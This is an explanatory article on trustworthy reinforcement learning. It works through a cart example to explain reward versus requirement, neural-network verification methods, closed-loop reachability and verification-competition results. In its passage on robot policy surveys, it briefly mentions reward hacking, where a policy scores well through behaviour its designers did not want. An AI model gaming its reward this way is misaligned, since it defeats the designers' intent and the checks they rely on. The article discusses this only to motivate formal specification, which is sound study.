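# Trustworthy reinforcement learning: how formal verification relates to robustness, stability and safety

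## Reinforcement learning and what it means to trust a learned policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and gradually changes its decision rule to collect more reward. This rule, called the policy, maps what the system observes to what it does next. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers (its weights), so no engineer can check it by reading it. Researchers in trustworthy reinforcement learning study what people need to know about such a policy before they rely on it, and how they could learn it. One method is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a precisely written condition in every case the model allows.

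The question matters most where nobody can undo a wrong action. In aviation, a collision-avoidance policy that advises a climb when it should advise a descent can make two aircraft collide, which may kill everyone on board. On a power grid, a policy that reroutes electricity badly can overload a line. Protective equipment then disconnects the line, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, and the failure can spread into a regional blackout. In drug dosing, an insulin controller that gives too much can cause seizures and loss of consciousness, while one that gives too little leaves the patient's blood sugar dangerously high.

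### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process. For example, suppose a cart runs on a straight track with a wall at 0 m and a target at 2 m, where the cart should come to rest. A motor can accelerate the cart at up to 2 m/s² in either direction. Ten times a second, a computer reads the cart's position and velocity and sets the acceleration.

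The state is everything about the cart that matters for its future, here its position $p$ and velocity $v$. The action is the acceleration $a$, any number from −2 to 2. The transition function gives the next state or, in an environment with some randomness, the probability of each possible next state. For the cart it is school mechanics with a time step of 0.1 seconds:

$$p' = p + 0.1\,v + 0.005\,a, \qquad v' = v + 0.1\,a$$

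This function is Markov if the next state depends only on the present state and action. A state that included only a cart's position would not meet this condition, since a cart at 3 m could be rolling either way. Adding the cart's velocity to the state solves this problem.

The reward function assigns a number to each step. Suppose the cart earns one point for every step that it spends within 10 cm of the target, and nothing otherwise. The last ingredient is the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A run with rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ has the return

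$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, an average over starting states and over whatever chance there is in the environment. The choice of $\gamma$ has large effects. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that the cart earns five seconds from now is worth about 0.6 of a point today. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is worth about 0.005.

For the cart, the policy network takes in two numbers and outputs one. Its weights start out random, so the cart lurches about at first. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, run the cart many times with some random variation in its actions, then adjust the weights slightly so that actions that came before high returns become more likely. Training doesn't use the equations above. Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement learning for control*, count it among the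 method's crucial advantages that the learner works from samples of transitions and rewards and needs no model of the system. Anyone who later wants to prove how the cart will move, however, needs those equations.

### Why a policy is not like an image classifier

A policy works in a closed loop with its environment, so each action affects the next observation. A mistake can therefore lead to situations that a better policy would never have met, whereas an image classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog still receives the same next image.

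The cart shows how an error grows. From rest at 4 m, the fastest way to the target is to accelerate towards it at full power for 1 m, then brake at full power for 1 m. The cart stops at 2 m after two seconds. If braking starts 10 cm late, the cart is moving slightly faster and stops 20 cm past the target. If braking starts only at the target, the cart stops exactly at the wall. Feedback can also reduce an error, since a decent policy drives the cart back after a small overshoot. Whether the loop amplifies or reduces errors depends on both the policy and the physics, so it can't be determined by inspecting the network alone.

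Theorists have quantified the worst case mostly for imitation learning, where a policy copies an expert's recorded decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the usual assumption that test data resemble training data fails here, because the policy influences its own future inputs. Suppose a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the states the expert visited, over a task of $T$ steps. A classifier with that error rate would make about $\varepsilon T$ mistakes. But the policy's first mistake may lead to a state the training data don't cover, and it may then err at every remaining step, so the bound on expected mistakes becomes $\varepsilon T^2$. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, this bound is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 expected mistakes for the classifier.

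Imitation errors can be worse when actions are continuous, as the cart's are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system damps out disturbances on its own. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the expert's recordings, and any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of them. The result covers policies learned only from recorded expert data, and it does not hold when those data are spread widely enough. It does not carry over to ordinary reinforcement learning, because a learner that practises in its own environment can correct its mistakes after seeing their consequences, though practice helps only in the states it reaches.

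### Reward and requirement

A reward is what the learner collects. A requirement is a condition that the system must meet whatever it collects. Three requirements for the cart, in words:

- Robustness: the cart reaches the 10 cm band around the target and stays in it, even if the position reading is wrong by up to 5 cm at any step.
- Stability: after a small push away from rest at the target, the cart stays close to the target and settles there again.
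- Safety: the cart never touches the wall.

Robustness, stability and safety must each hold in every case in some set, such as every sensor error up to 5 cm, every small push, or every moment of every run. Expected return is an average, so a policy can have a high expected return and still violate any of these properties.

To start with safety, suppose engineers test two policies in a thousand runs each, every run lasting ten seconds and starting from rest near 4 m. The fast policy reaches the band after 2 seconds and collects 80 points, except in one run, where it brakes too late, hits the wall and scores nothing. Its average is 79.92. The cautious policy takes 2.5 seconds, never hits anything, and averages 75. Reinforcement learning will favor the fast policy because its average is higher. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022)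 calls such policies "tempting", meaning that they earn more reward than the best policy that satisfies the safety constraint.

Penalising crashes favours the cautious policy only if the penalty is large enough. A penalty of 1,000 points lowers the fast policy's average to 78.92, which is still well above the cautious policy's. The penalty has to exceed 4,920 points before the cautious policy scores higher, and if the crash happened once in a million runs, it would have to be nearly five million. Whether a finite penalty is large enough therefore depends on the crash probability, which the designer usually does not know.

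A high score does not show that a policy is stable either. After reaching the target, a policy can rock the cart 9 cm to either side of it forever, never settling, and still collect every available point. The score also leaves out anything that happens after the tenth second. Buşoniu and colleagues report that even an optimal policy can be unstable under discounting unless $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. If every test run used an accurate sensor, the average score also does not measure robustness to a sensor that is 5 cm off.

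Even people who care only about reward miss a lot if they look only at averages. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) proposed a set of reliability metrics, applied them to common algorithms, and found strengths and weaknesses that mean or median performance had hidden.

### How the field came to define trust

Control engineers worried about stability and safety long before anyone wrote about trustworthy reinforcement learning. Their standard goals are to stabilise a system around an operating point, to follow a set path, or to keep the state within a range. Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, started from the conflict between performance and stability, which limits how aggressive a controller can be. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, achieved some performance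 and some stability by restricting the learner to actions that reduce an energy-like quantity. The system therefore moved toward its goal whichever of these actions the learner chose, even during training.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defined safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance "and/or" respect safety constraints, during learning "and/or" deployment. This leaves open both what must be ensured and when, so a policy that crashes a hundred carts in training and none afterwards could count as safe if only deployment matters. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) wanted safety during both training and deployment, because a robot should not damage its own hardware while exploring. In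 the same year, Buşoniu and colleagues described a philosophical divide between artificial-intelligence researchers, who looked almost exclusively at performance on a reward of their own choosing, and the control community, whose objectives revolved around stability. They considered stable reinforcement learning effectively an open problem.

The 2022 survey by Xu and colleagues gathered much of this under the word "trustworthy", which it divided into robustness, safety and generalisation. Robustness means good worst-case performance when observations, actions, dynamics or rewards differ from what the learner assumed. Safety means keeping some measure of cost below a threshold, and generalisation means performing well in environments other than those of training. Robustness and generalisation overlap, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, since a policy that copes with unfamiliar dynamics is robust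 to a change in dynamics. Verification comes up only near the end, under the name of certification, as a direction for future research. Xu and colleagues observed that existing certificates mostly covered small, bounded changes to a policy's input, and that the properties they certified, such as the chosen action staying the same, were not practical enough for safe deployment.

Two surveys from 2026 continue from that one. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) covers what can be proved about a policy after training. It classifies methods by whether their guarantees are absolute or probabilistic, how strong the guarantees are, and whether they apply to a single decision or a whole sequence of them. Robustness and safety are now among the properties to verify, along with reachability, for example that the system completes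 its task. The 2022 complaint still applies, though, because the most mature tools check one decision at a time, and a policy that passes at every step may still violate safety as errors accumulate over a long run.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) devotes half of its survey to verification and half to training, where a precisely written requirement can guide the learner from the start. It raises two objections to relying on reward. The first is reward hacking, in which a policy scores well through behaviour its designers did not want. The second is that rewards are a clumsy way to specify a task. In the survey's example, a robot must keep visiting two offices forever, stay out of the conference room whenever it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. A line of temporal logic, a notation for statements about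 what happens over time, expresses this exactly, while a reward function that rewards only this behaviour is much harder to write.

None of the three surveys makes stability one of its main categories. They introduce it through the mathematical tools that control engineers developed to prove it, which is odd because those engineers regard stability as the central requirement.

Other writers use "trustworthy" differently. Wei (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, approaches it through constraints built into the learning process. *Trustworthy AI* (2021), a survey of artificial intelligence in general, treats safety and robustness together as just one of six dimensions. The other five are fairness, explainability, privacy, accountability and environmental well-being. Xu and colleagues set most of these five aside as "extrinsic", meaning that they concern people's relation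 to the system more than its behaviour in its environment. This boundary is sensible for a technical survey, but a hospital choosing a dosing system should consider the excluded dimensions too.

Even within the narrower sense, some definitions refer to reward and others to a requirement. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), a paper on software that relieves overloaded power grids, measures resilience partly by the area between the reward curves of an undisturbed and a disturbed system. This measure is useful for comparing agents, but it does not establish that every line stayed within its limit, because an agent could lose very little reward overall and still overload one line badly.

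### A property and a way of establishing it

Robustness, stability and safety are properties of a system, while verification is a way of finding out whether a system has a property. Keeping the two apart clears up much of the confusion in this literature. Perkins and Barto already made this distinction in 2002. They first defined five properties in terms of a set of states $T$: the system remains in $T$, reaches $T$, reaches $T$ and remains there, returns to $T$ infinitely often, or converges to $T$. If $T$ is the set of all states in which the cart is clear of the wall, "remains in $T$" is the safety requirement. If $T$ contains only the state of rest at 2 m, "converges to $T$" is the settling part of the stability requirement.

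Computer scientists often study the first four properties by model checking, which explores every possible execution of a system and works best when the number of states is finite. Control theorists usually study the fifth with Lyapunov functions, the energy-like quantities that Perkins and Barto used in their design. When the state set may be infinite, all five properties are undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every system. Each practical method therefore works for some class of systems and some kinds of property, and must make assumptions about both.

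Engineers can check the same property in several ways. To find out whether the cart ever hits the wall, an engineer can run it a thousand times, search deliberately for a start that makes it crash, or try to prove that it never does. A search that finds a crash shows that the cart can hit the wall, but Manganaris and colleagues note that such a search guarantees nothing if it finds no crash. The engineer can also install a monitor that watches the cart in operation and halts it when trouble is near. This changes the system as well as providing evidence about it.

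"Verified" describes what someone has proved about a policy, while "robust", "stable" and "safe" describe how the policy behaves. A cart can be safe without a proof, and proving it safe does not change how it moves. A buyer also learns very little from the word "verified" without knowing which property was proved. For example, if the last layer of the cart's network clips every output to the range from −2 to 2, it is easy to prove that the policy never requests more than 2 m/s². The proof holds for every possible input, but a cart with that policy can still drive into the wall.

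## How formal verification of a policy works

The limit of 2 m/s² was easy to prove because it depends only on the network's last layer. Most useful properties depend on all the weights. To prove them, engineers use a verifier, a program that takes a network and a specification and searches for a proof that the network meets the specification, or for a counterexample. A specification is a requirement written precisely enough to check mathematically. The simplest specifications concern a single decision.

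### A question about one decision

Let $f$ be the policy network, $X$ a set of inputs, and $Y$ a set of unsafe outputs. Verification checks whether any $x$ in $X$ gives an $f(x)$ in $Y$. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification. In their example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead and must not drive forward. $X$ contains every sensor reading that noise could produce in that situation, and $Y$ contains every output that makes the robot choose "forward". This check requires no model of the robot or the room, so engineers can use general tools for neural networks.

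A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, a French tool whose developers consider it sound in general and complete for networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU, the most common nonlinear part of a network, outputs its input $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

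Suppose a very simple cart policy reads only the position $x$, in metres, and has two neurons:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x-0.8), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The cart accelerates towards the wall if $y$ is positive. Its engineers want to rule that out between 1 m and 1.4 m, so $X$ is the interval $[1, 1.4]$ and $Y$ is every $y > 0$. On this interval both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, so $y$ is −0.2 throughout and the policy is safe there. A network with thousands of neurons can't be checked by inspection like this, so a verifier has to find the answer systematically.

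### Exact search

Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once a verifier fixes the mode of every neuron, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming (a standard, fast technique) can find out whether an unsafe output exists. The cart's two neurons have four combinations of modes:

- $h_1$ on, $h_2$ on: $x$ is at least 1 and $y = -0.2$, which is safe.
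- $h_1$ on, $h_2$ off: $x$ would have to be at least 1 and at most 0.8, which is impossible.
- $h_1$ off, $h_2$ on: $x$ is between 0.8 and 1. Only $x = 1$ belongs to $X$, and there $y = -0.2$.
- $h_1$ off, $h_2$ off: $x$ is at most 0.8, outside $X$.

No combination contains an unsafe output, which proves the property. But $n$ neurons have $2^n$ combinations, so a network with 300 neurons has about $2 \times 10^{90}$. An exact verifier is useful only if it can rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

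Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers do this by learning from contradictions. Once such a solver has found that $h_1$ cannot be on while $h_2$ is off, it never tries that pair again, whatever modes the other neurons of a larger network are in. Mixed-integer programming solvers write the same problem as inequalities. For a neuron with output $h$ and an input $a$ that lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, they introduce a variable $z$, which is 1 for on and 0 for off:

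$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge a, \qquad h \le u z, \qquad h \le a - l(1-z)$$

Setting $z = 1$ forces $h = a$, and setting $z = 0$ forces $h = 0$. The solver first lets every $z$ take fractional values, which leaves one easy linear problem, then restricts $z$ to 0 or 1 only where the fractional solution is inconclusive.

### Bound propagation

A cheaper approach gives up on exact answers. The verifier pushes the whole set $X$ through the network layer by layer and computes a set that certainly contains every possible output. This is an over-approximation, since it may also contain outputs that the network never produces. There are three possible outcomes:

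- The set is disjoint from $Y$. No input in $X$ gives an unsafe output, so the policy is safe on $X$.
- The set lies inside $Y$. Every input in $X$ gives an unsafe output, so the policy violates the property.
- The set lies partly inside $Y$. The verifier can't tell whether the unsafe part contains real outputs, so it has decided nothing.

In Marzari and colleagues' formal definition of the method, the policy violates the property if and only if the set lies inside $Y$. This covers only containment, so a policy that takes the forbidden action on half of $X$ would pass under a literal reading. The definition should also include the other two outcomes.

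The simplest bounds are intervals. For $x$ in $[1, 1.4]$, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.4 and $h_2$ between 0.2 and 0.6, so their difference $y$ lies between $0 - 0.6 = -0.6$ and $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$. Because this range includes positive values, interval bounds cannot prove that $y$ is negative, even though its true value is always −0.2. The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent, when both depend on the same position. To get $y = 0.2$, the cart would have to be at 1.4 m for $h_1$ and at 1 m for $h_2$.

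Linear bounds keep track of it. The verifier stores two linear functions of the input, one below the network's output and one above it, instead of two numbers. On $[1, 1.4]$ both neurons are on, so the linear functions are exact and give $y = -0.2$.

The method loses precision only at neurons that could be either on or off. Widen $X$ to $[0.6, 1.4]$ and both neurons become uncertain. The true maximum of $y$ is now 0, so the policy is still safe. A straight line that lies above $h_1$ on this interval is $0.5(x - 0.6)$, and any line $\alpha(x - 0.8)$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 lies below $h_2$, so

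$$y \le 0.5(x-0.6) - \alpha(x-0.8)$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the largest value of the right-hand side is 0.4, no better than with intervals. With $\alpha = 1$ it is 0.2. The best choice, $\alpha = 0.5$, lowers it to 0.1, which is still above zero and so does not settle the question. Verifiers tune these slopes automatically, much as one trains a network.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to settle whether a property holds, the verifier can split the problem and bound each piece separately. In the example, interval bounds on $[1, 1.4]$ can be refined by cutting the interval at 1.2. On $[1, 1.2]$, $h_1$ is at most 0.2 and $h_2$ is at least 0.2, so $y \le 0$. On $[1.2, 1.4]$, $h_1$ is at most 0.4 and $h_2$ is at least 0.4, so again $y \le 0$. Interval bounds therefore prove after one cut that the output is never positive. The bound of 0 is still well above the true value of −0.2,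 but the proof only requires that the bound not be positive.

Splitting the input range works well when a policy has few inputs. With a hundred inputs, halving each range once produces $2^{100}$ pieces, so verifiers often split instead on whether a neuron is on or off. On the wider interval $[0.6, 1.4]$, the best linear bound cannot complete the proof, but splitting on $h_1$ can. If $h_1$ is off, $y = -h_2$, which is never positive. If it is on, $h_1 = x - 1$ and $h_2$ is at least $x - 0.8$, so $y \le -0.2$.

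In a deep network, fixing the mode of a hidden neuron restricts the input in a complicated way, and plain bound propagation cannot use the restriction. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that the 2021 method β-CROWN solves this by adding the restriction to the bounds as a penalty term and tuning the penalty together with the slopes. Graphics processors can then bound many subproblems at once. In the worst case, the splitting continues until every neuron has a fixed mode, and the verifier must check the same $2^n$ combinations as exact search.

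Some verifiers compute the whole set of inputs in $X$ that give unsafe outputs. Engineers can use this set to decide where to collect more training data, for example. On VCAS, a benchmark of advisories for avoiding mid-air collisions, Marzari and colleagues report that exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds. Three approximate methods covered slightly more than 90% of the unsafe set in 0.3, 0.65 and 12.8 seconds, with error rates of at most 0.06%. On CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole, coverage was only about 76%. A map of 90% of the unsafe inputs is very useful for debugging, but it doesn't show that the policy is safe on the inputs outside the map, since these include the other 10%.

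### How hard the problem is

Step-wise verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The proof encodes a logic problem called 3-SAT as a network. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause has three terms, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron $\text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. The sum of one such neuron per clause is zero exactly when all the clauses hold. A few more neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1, so the network can output zero exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Listing or counting all the unsafe inputs is harder still (#P-hard).

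Verification is NP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, which is an open question. Writers on verification often call its worst-case running time exponential, which is a fair description of existing methods but hasn't been proven for all possible ones.

Until recently, lower bounds on verification time could rest on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. Since a 3-SAT puzzle with $n$ variables becomes a network with $n$ inputs, the hypothesis implied that verification needs time exponential in the number of inputs. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that week, so it can no longer support such bounds. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of the new 3-SAT algorithm as roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$. The saving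 is small in practice, since $\sqrt{\log n}$ is only about 3.7 even for a million variables.

Engineers can also learn little from worst cases about the networks they want to verify. The best evidence comes from running verification tools on those networks.

### ACAS Xu and the verification competition

The most frequently verified networks come from ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process and solved it by dynamic programming, which computes the best action for each state from a known model. This produced a very large table of advisories, which they compressed about a thousandfold by training 45 small networks to reproduce it. The networks therefore copy a computed policy instead of learning one by trial and error, but the verification task is the same either way.

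Each network has 300 neurons and chooses between five advisories: do nothing, or turn left or right, weakly or strongly. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier for these networks. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming, to handle ReLUs, and it treats a neuron's two modes as separate cases only when necessary. One of the ten properties they checked requires a turn whenever the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

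In 2026, three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports these results from an annual contest in which organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 questions in 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and answered 3,164 of them. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. A deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds, without any splitting. It answered 1,551, so more than half of the questions needed a stronger method.

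Five of the benchmarks concern control:

| Benchmark | What the verifier must settle | Questions | Tools that answered all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | whether a network gives the right kind of advisory | 186 | 3 |
| LinearizeNN | whether a taxiing aircraft's controller stays close to a linear approximation | 60 | 9 |
| cersyve | whether a learned safety certificate holds over a whole bounded state space | 12 | 3 |
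| LSNC-ReLU | whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable | 80 | 2 |
| Adaptive cruise control | properties of a nonlinear cruise-control system | 50 | 1 |

Results were most lopsided on LSNC-ReLU, where α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 properties and refuted 12, while no other tool proved any, even though the network has only 275 parameters. Yet α,β-CROWN answered all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each of those questions concerns altered versions of one image, in some cases with a single pixel changed, whereas the quadrotor questions in LSNC-ReLU cover whole regions of the state space. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a policy will be to verify.

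In cersyve and LSNC-ReLU, the network under test also includes the physics and the certificate, a function whose properties guarantee safety or stability. A tool made for single decisions can then check long-run behaviour, provided someone has already found a suitable certificate.

Eight of the 13 tools lost points for incorrect answers. The organisers deduct 150 points for each one and award 10 for a correct answer. Agate's 955 penalties came largely from a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples, but NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94, and even α,β-CROWN had one.

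The scoring cannot catch every mistake either. SobolBox got full marks on LinearizeNN with 59 "proofs", though its developer calls such answers high-confidence but unsound, because the tool samples outputs and never bounds them. On a benchmark of vision transformers, the tool ACT reported that it had proved all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have a better method for this benchmark, or a bug. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools because they removed most of the properties with counterexamples. One long-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

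### From one decision to a whole run

None of the 186 ACAS Xu questions involves the motion of an aircraft, so they don't test whether the right kind of turn advisory may still come too late. To prove that aircraft stay apart, or that a cart stays off the wall, a verifier has to follow the whole closed loop. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats closed-loop verification as a separate problem from network verification, and the ARCH-COMP contest has a category for it. Only three of the methods in Marzari and colleagues' table reason about more than one step, and the team found no standard benchmarks for comparing such methods.

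Akinwande and colleagues state the problem in terms of sets. Let $X_0$ be the set of possible starting states and $X_{t+1}$ the set of states that the closed loop can reach in one step from $X_t$, for every disturbance the model allows. The avoid property requires that no $X_t$ up to the time limit contains an unsafe state. For the cart with a ten-second limit, no state in the first hundred steps may have $p \le 0$. The reach property requires that every starting state leads into a goal set, such as the 10 cm band, at some step before the limit. A cart can satisfy this property even if it passes through the band and leaves on the other side.

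A verifier can rarely compute these sets exactly, so it over-approximates each one and starts the next step from the result, which carries any excess into all later steps. For example, if the cart brakes in proportion to its speed, with $a = -v$, the true update is $v' = v + 0.1a = 0.9v$, so the speed falls by a tenth at every step. If the initial velocity can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s, interval arithmetic puts the acceleration between −0.1 and 0.1 as well, and the new velocity within $0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11$ of zero. The computed bound therefore grows by a tenth, although the true range shrinks. After three seconds the bound is ±1.7 m/s, whereas the true range is about ±0.004 m/s.

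The same mistake occurs here as with $h_1$ and $h_2$, because interval arithmetic allows for a cart that moves right at full speed while accelerating to the right, which this policy never does. Nonlinear physics also loosens the bounds, because the verifier has to enclose a curved function between simpler ones. Splitting the starting set helps, but dividing the range of each of six state variables into ten already gives a million pieces.

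Akinwande and colleagues divide the existing tools into two families. Propagative tools push a set forward one step at a time, as in the example, but use more sophisticated shapes than intervals. They can handle larger networks but lose precision with each step. Combinatorial tools write the policy and the physics over many steps as one mixed-integer problem. This preserves the relations between quantities but becomes unmanageable for large networks. A policy with 300 neurons run for 100 steps gives a problem with 30,000 neurons.

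Akinwande and colleagues designed their algorithm, CLIPPER, to match the precision of the combinatorial tools with less computation. It encloses the nonlinear physics between linear functions, so that the physics can be treated as another layer of the network, and joins copies of the network and physics for successive time steps into a single graph. It then propagates linear bounds through the whole graph, and where they are too loose, it splits either a neuron or the enclosure of the physics. The researchers report significant improvements over earlier tools, but the method still covers only a fixed number of steps.

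To prove a property for all future time, a verifier can look for a set that the system cannot leave. With exact bounds, the braking cart's velocity range shrinks from ±0.1 to ±0.09 m/s in one step. The new range lies inside the old one, so the velocity will never leave ±0.1. More generally, if the set computed for some step falls inside the set for an earlier step, the bounds computed so far cover all future time. This never happens with the looser interval bounds, because ±0.11 does not fit inside ±0.1. The precision of the bounds therefore affects which properties a tool can prove, as well as how quickly it proves them.

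### Working backwards from a collision

A verifier can also start from the unsafe states and work backward to find how the system could have reached them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow each advisory instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. A real system would face much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

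Bak and Tran's method changes the system slightly by rounding the state to a grid before passing it to the network. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, so the verifier can run it on each one, whatever the network's size or architecture. Bak and Tran divided the collision states, in which the aircraft are level with each other and within 500 feet horizontally, into small regions. For each region, they computed exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only those earlier states in which the network would have given the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this until either no earlier states remained or they reached a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's operating range. Reaching such a state means that the aircraft can get from a normal start to a collision.

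A route to a collision found on the grid might exist only because of the rounding. When the proof failed, Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found cases where the original networks, without any rounding, also let the aircraft collide. They could prove the rounded system safe with tighter limits on the speed of the controlled aircraft.

The result shows how little the step-wise properties establish. Researchers had spent years proving that these networks give sensible advisories in particular situations, but the same networks could still steer an aircraft into a collision under ideal conditions. The networks were an early prototype, so the result does not show that any system in service is unsafe.

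### Requirements about time

Reaching and avoiding cover many requirements but not all of them. Linear temporal logic, the notation behind the office robot's instructions, adds operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" to ordinary logic. Two requirements for the cart become

$$\Box\,(p > 0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Diamond\Box\,(|p - 2| \le 0.1)$$

In words, the cart always stays clear of the wall, and from some moment on it stays in the band. A cart that passes through the band without staying there satisfies the reach property but violates the formula on the right.

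Signal temporal logic adds deadlines. The formula $\Diamond_{[0,3]}\Box_{[0,7]}(|p-2| \le 0.1)$ requires the cart to enter the band within three seconds and stay there for at least the next seven. Manganaris and colleagues explain that each formula also yields a number that measures by how much a given run satisfies or violates it. For "the cart always stays clear of the wall", this number is the smallest distance to the wall during the run. Researchers call this number "robustness", which is confusing because it describes a single run and does not cover sensor errors or other disturbances.

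A model checker first translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads a run step by step and tracks how much of the requirement the system has met. For a robot that must visit two offices again and again, a three-state automaton can record which office is due next and accept a run if the robot completes the cycle infinitely often. The model checker pairs every state of the closed loop with every state of the automaton and searches the pairs for a run that fails. Marzari and colleagues warn that the paired system can be exponentially larger than the original. The search also needs a finite number of states. For the cart, a grid of 1 cm and 1 cm/s over 4 m of track and speeds up to 4 m/s in either direction has about 320,000 cells. A second cart on the same track would raise this to about 100 billion.

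### When the environment is random

All the methods so far treat an unlikely failure the same as a likely one. If the cart's brakes occasionally slip, some sequence of slips will send it into the wall, so a verifier that checks every possible run will correctly report a violation. An engineer may also want to know how likely the crash is, which probabilistic model checking can compute from a model that includes the probability of each transition. Once the policy is fixed, a Markov decision process has no choices left, and the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state can be found by solving a set of equations.

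Suppose a cart that approaches the target stops in the band with probability 0.9 and overshoots with probability 0.1. After an overshoot it hits the wall with probability 0.05, and otherwise turns round and approaches again. Let $q$ be the probability of eventually hitting the wall from an approach, and $r$ the same probability after an overshoot. Then

$$q = 0.1\,r, \qquad r = 0.05 + 0.95\,q$$

which gives $q \approx 0.0055$. The cart violates the requirement never to touch the wall and meets a requirement to touch it in at most 1% of runs. The calculation includes runs with any number of overshoots, and it involves no sampling error because it involves no sampling.

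Other methods with "probabilistic" in their name do sample. They simulate many runs, or evaluate the network at many inputs, and conclude that a property holds with some stated confidence. They scale to larger policies, but their conclusion may be wrong. Probabilistic model checking instead calculates the probability that the cart satisfies the property, and the calculation is exact for the model. A reported "99%" can therefore be either that probability or the confidence level of a conclusion drawn from samples.

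Policies with memory are hard to verify with nearly all these methods. Many policies keep an internal record of past observations because a single observation doesn't reveal the whole state, so their next action depends on that record as well as on the current input. A verifier that allows any record will find failures that no real history could produce, but working out which records can occur requires following the closed loop through every possible past. Marzari and colleagues list this as an open problem. They say the same of transformers, the architecture behind language models, whose attention layers do not split into on and off modes as ReLUs do.

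## Robustness to error, change and attack

A verifier checks a policy over a set of cases that someone has chosen in advance. For robustness, choosing that set is most of the work, because researchers use the word for resistance to four different kinds of trouble:

| Kind of trouble | What varies | Over what set | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation error | the reading the policy receives, while the true state stays the same | every reading within a stated distance of the truth | the requirement, or a minimum return, for every sequence of readings |
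| Error in the assumed dynamics | the transition function | every transition function in a stated set | the same, for one fixed policy under every function |
| Hostile agents | what another agent does | every strategy that the rules or the physics allow | the same, against every strategy |
| Shift (generalisation) | the situation as a whole | usually just a collection of new environments | good performance, usually on average |

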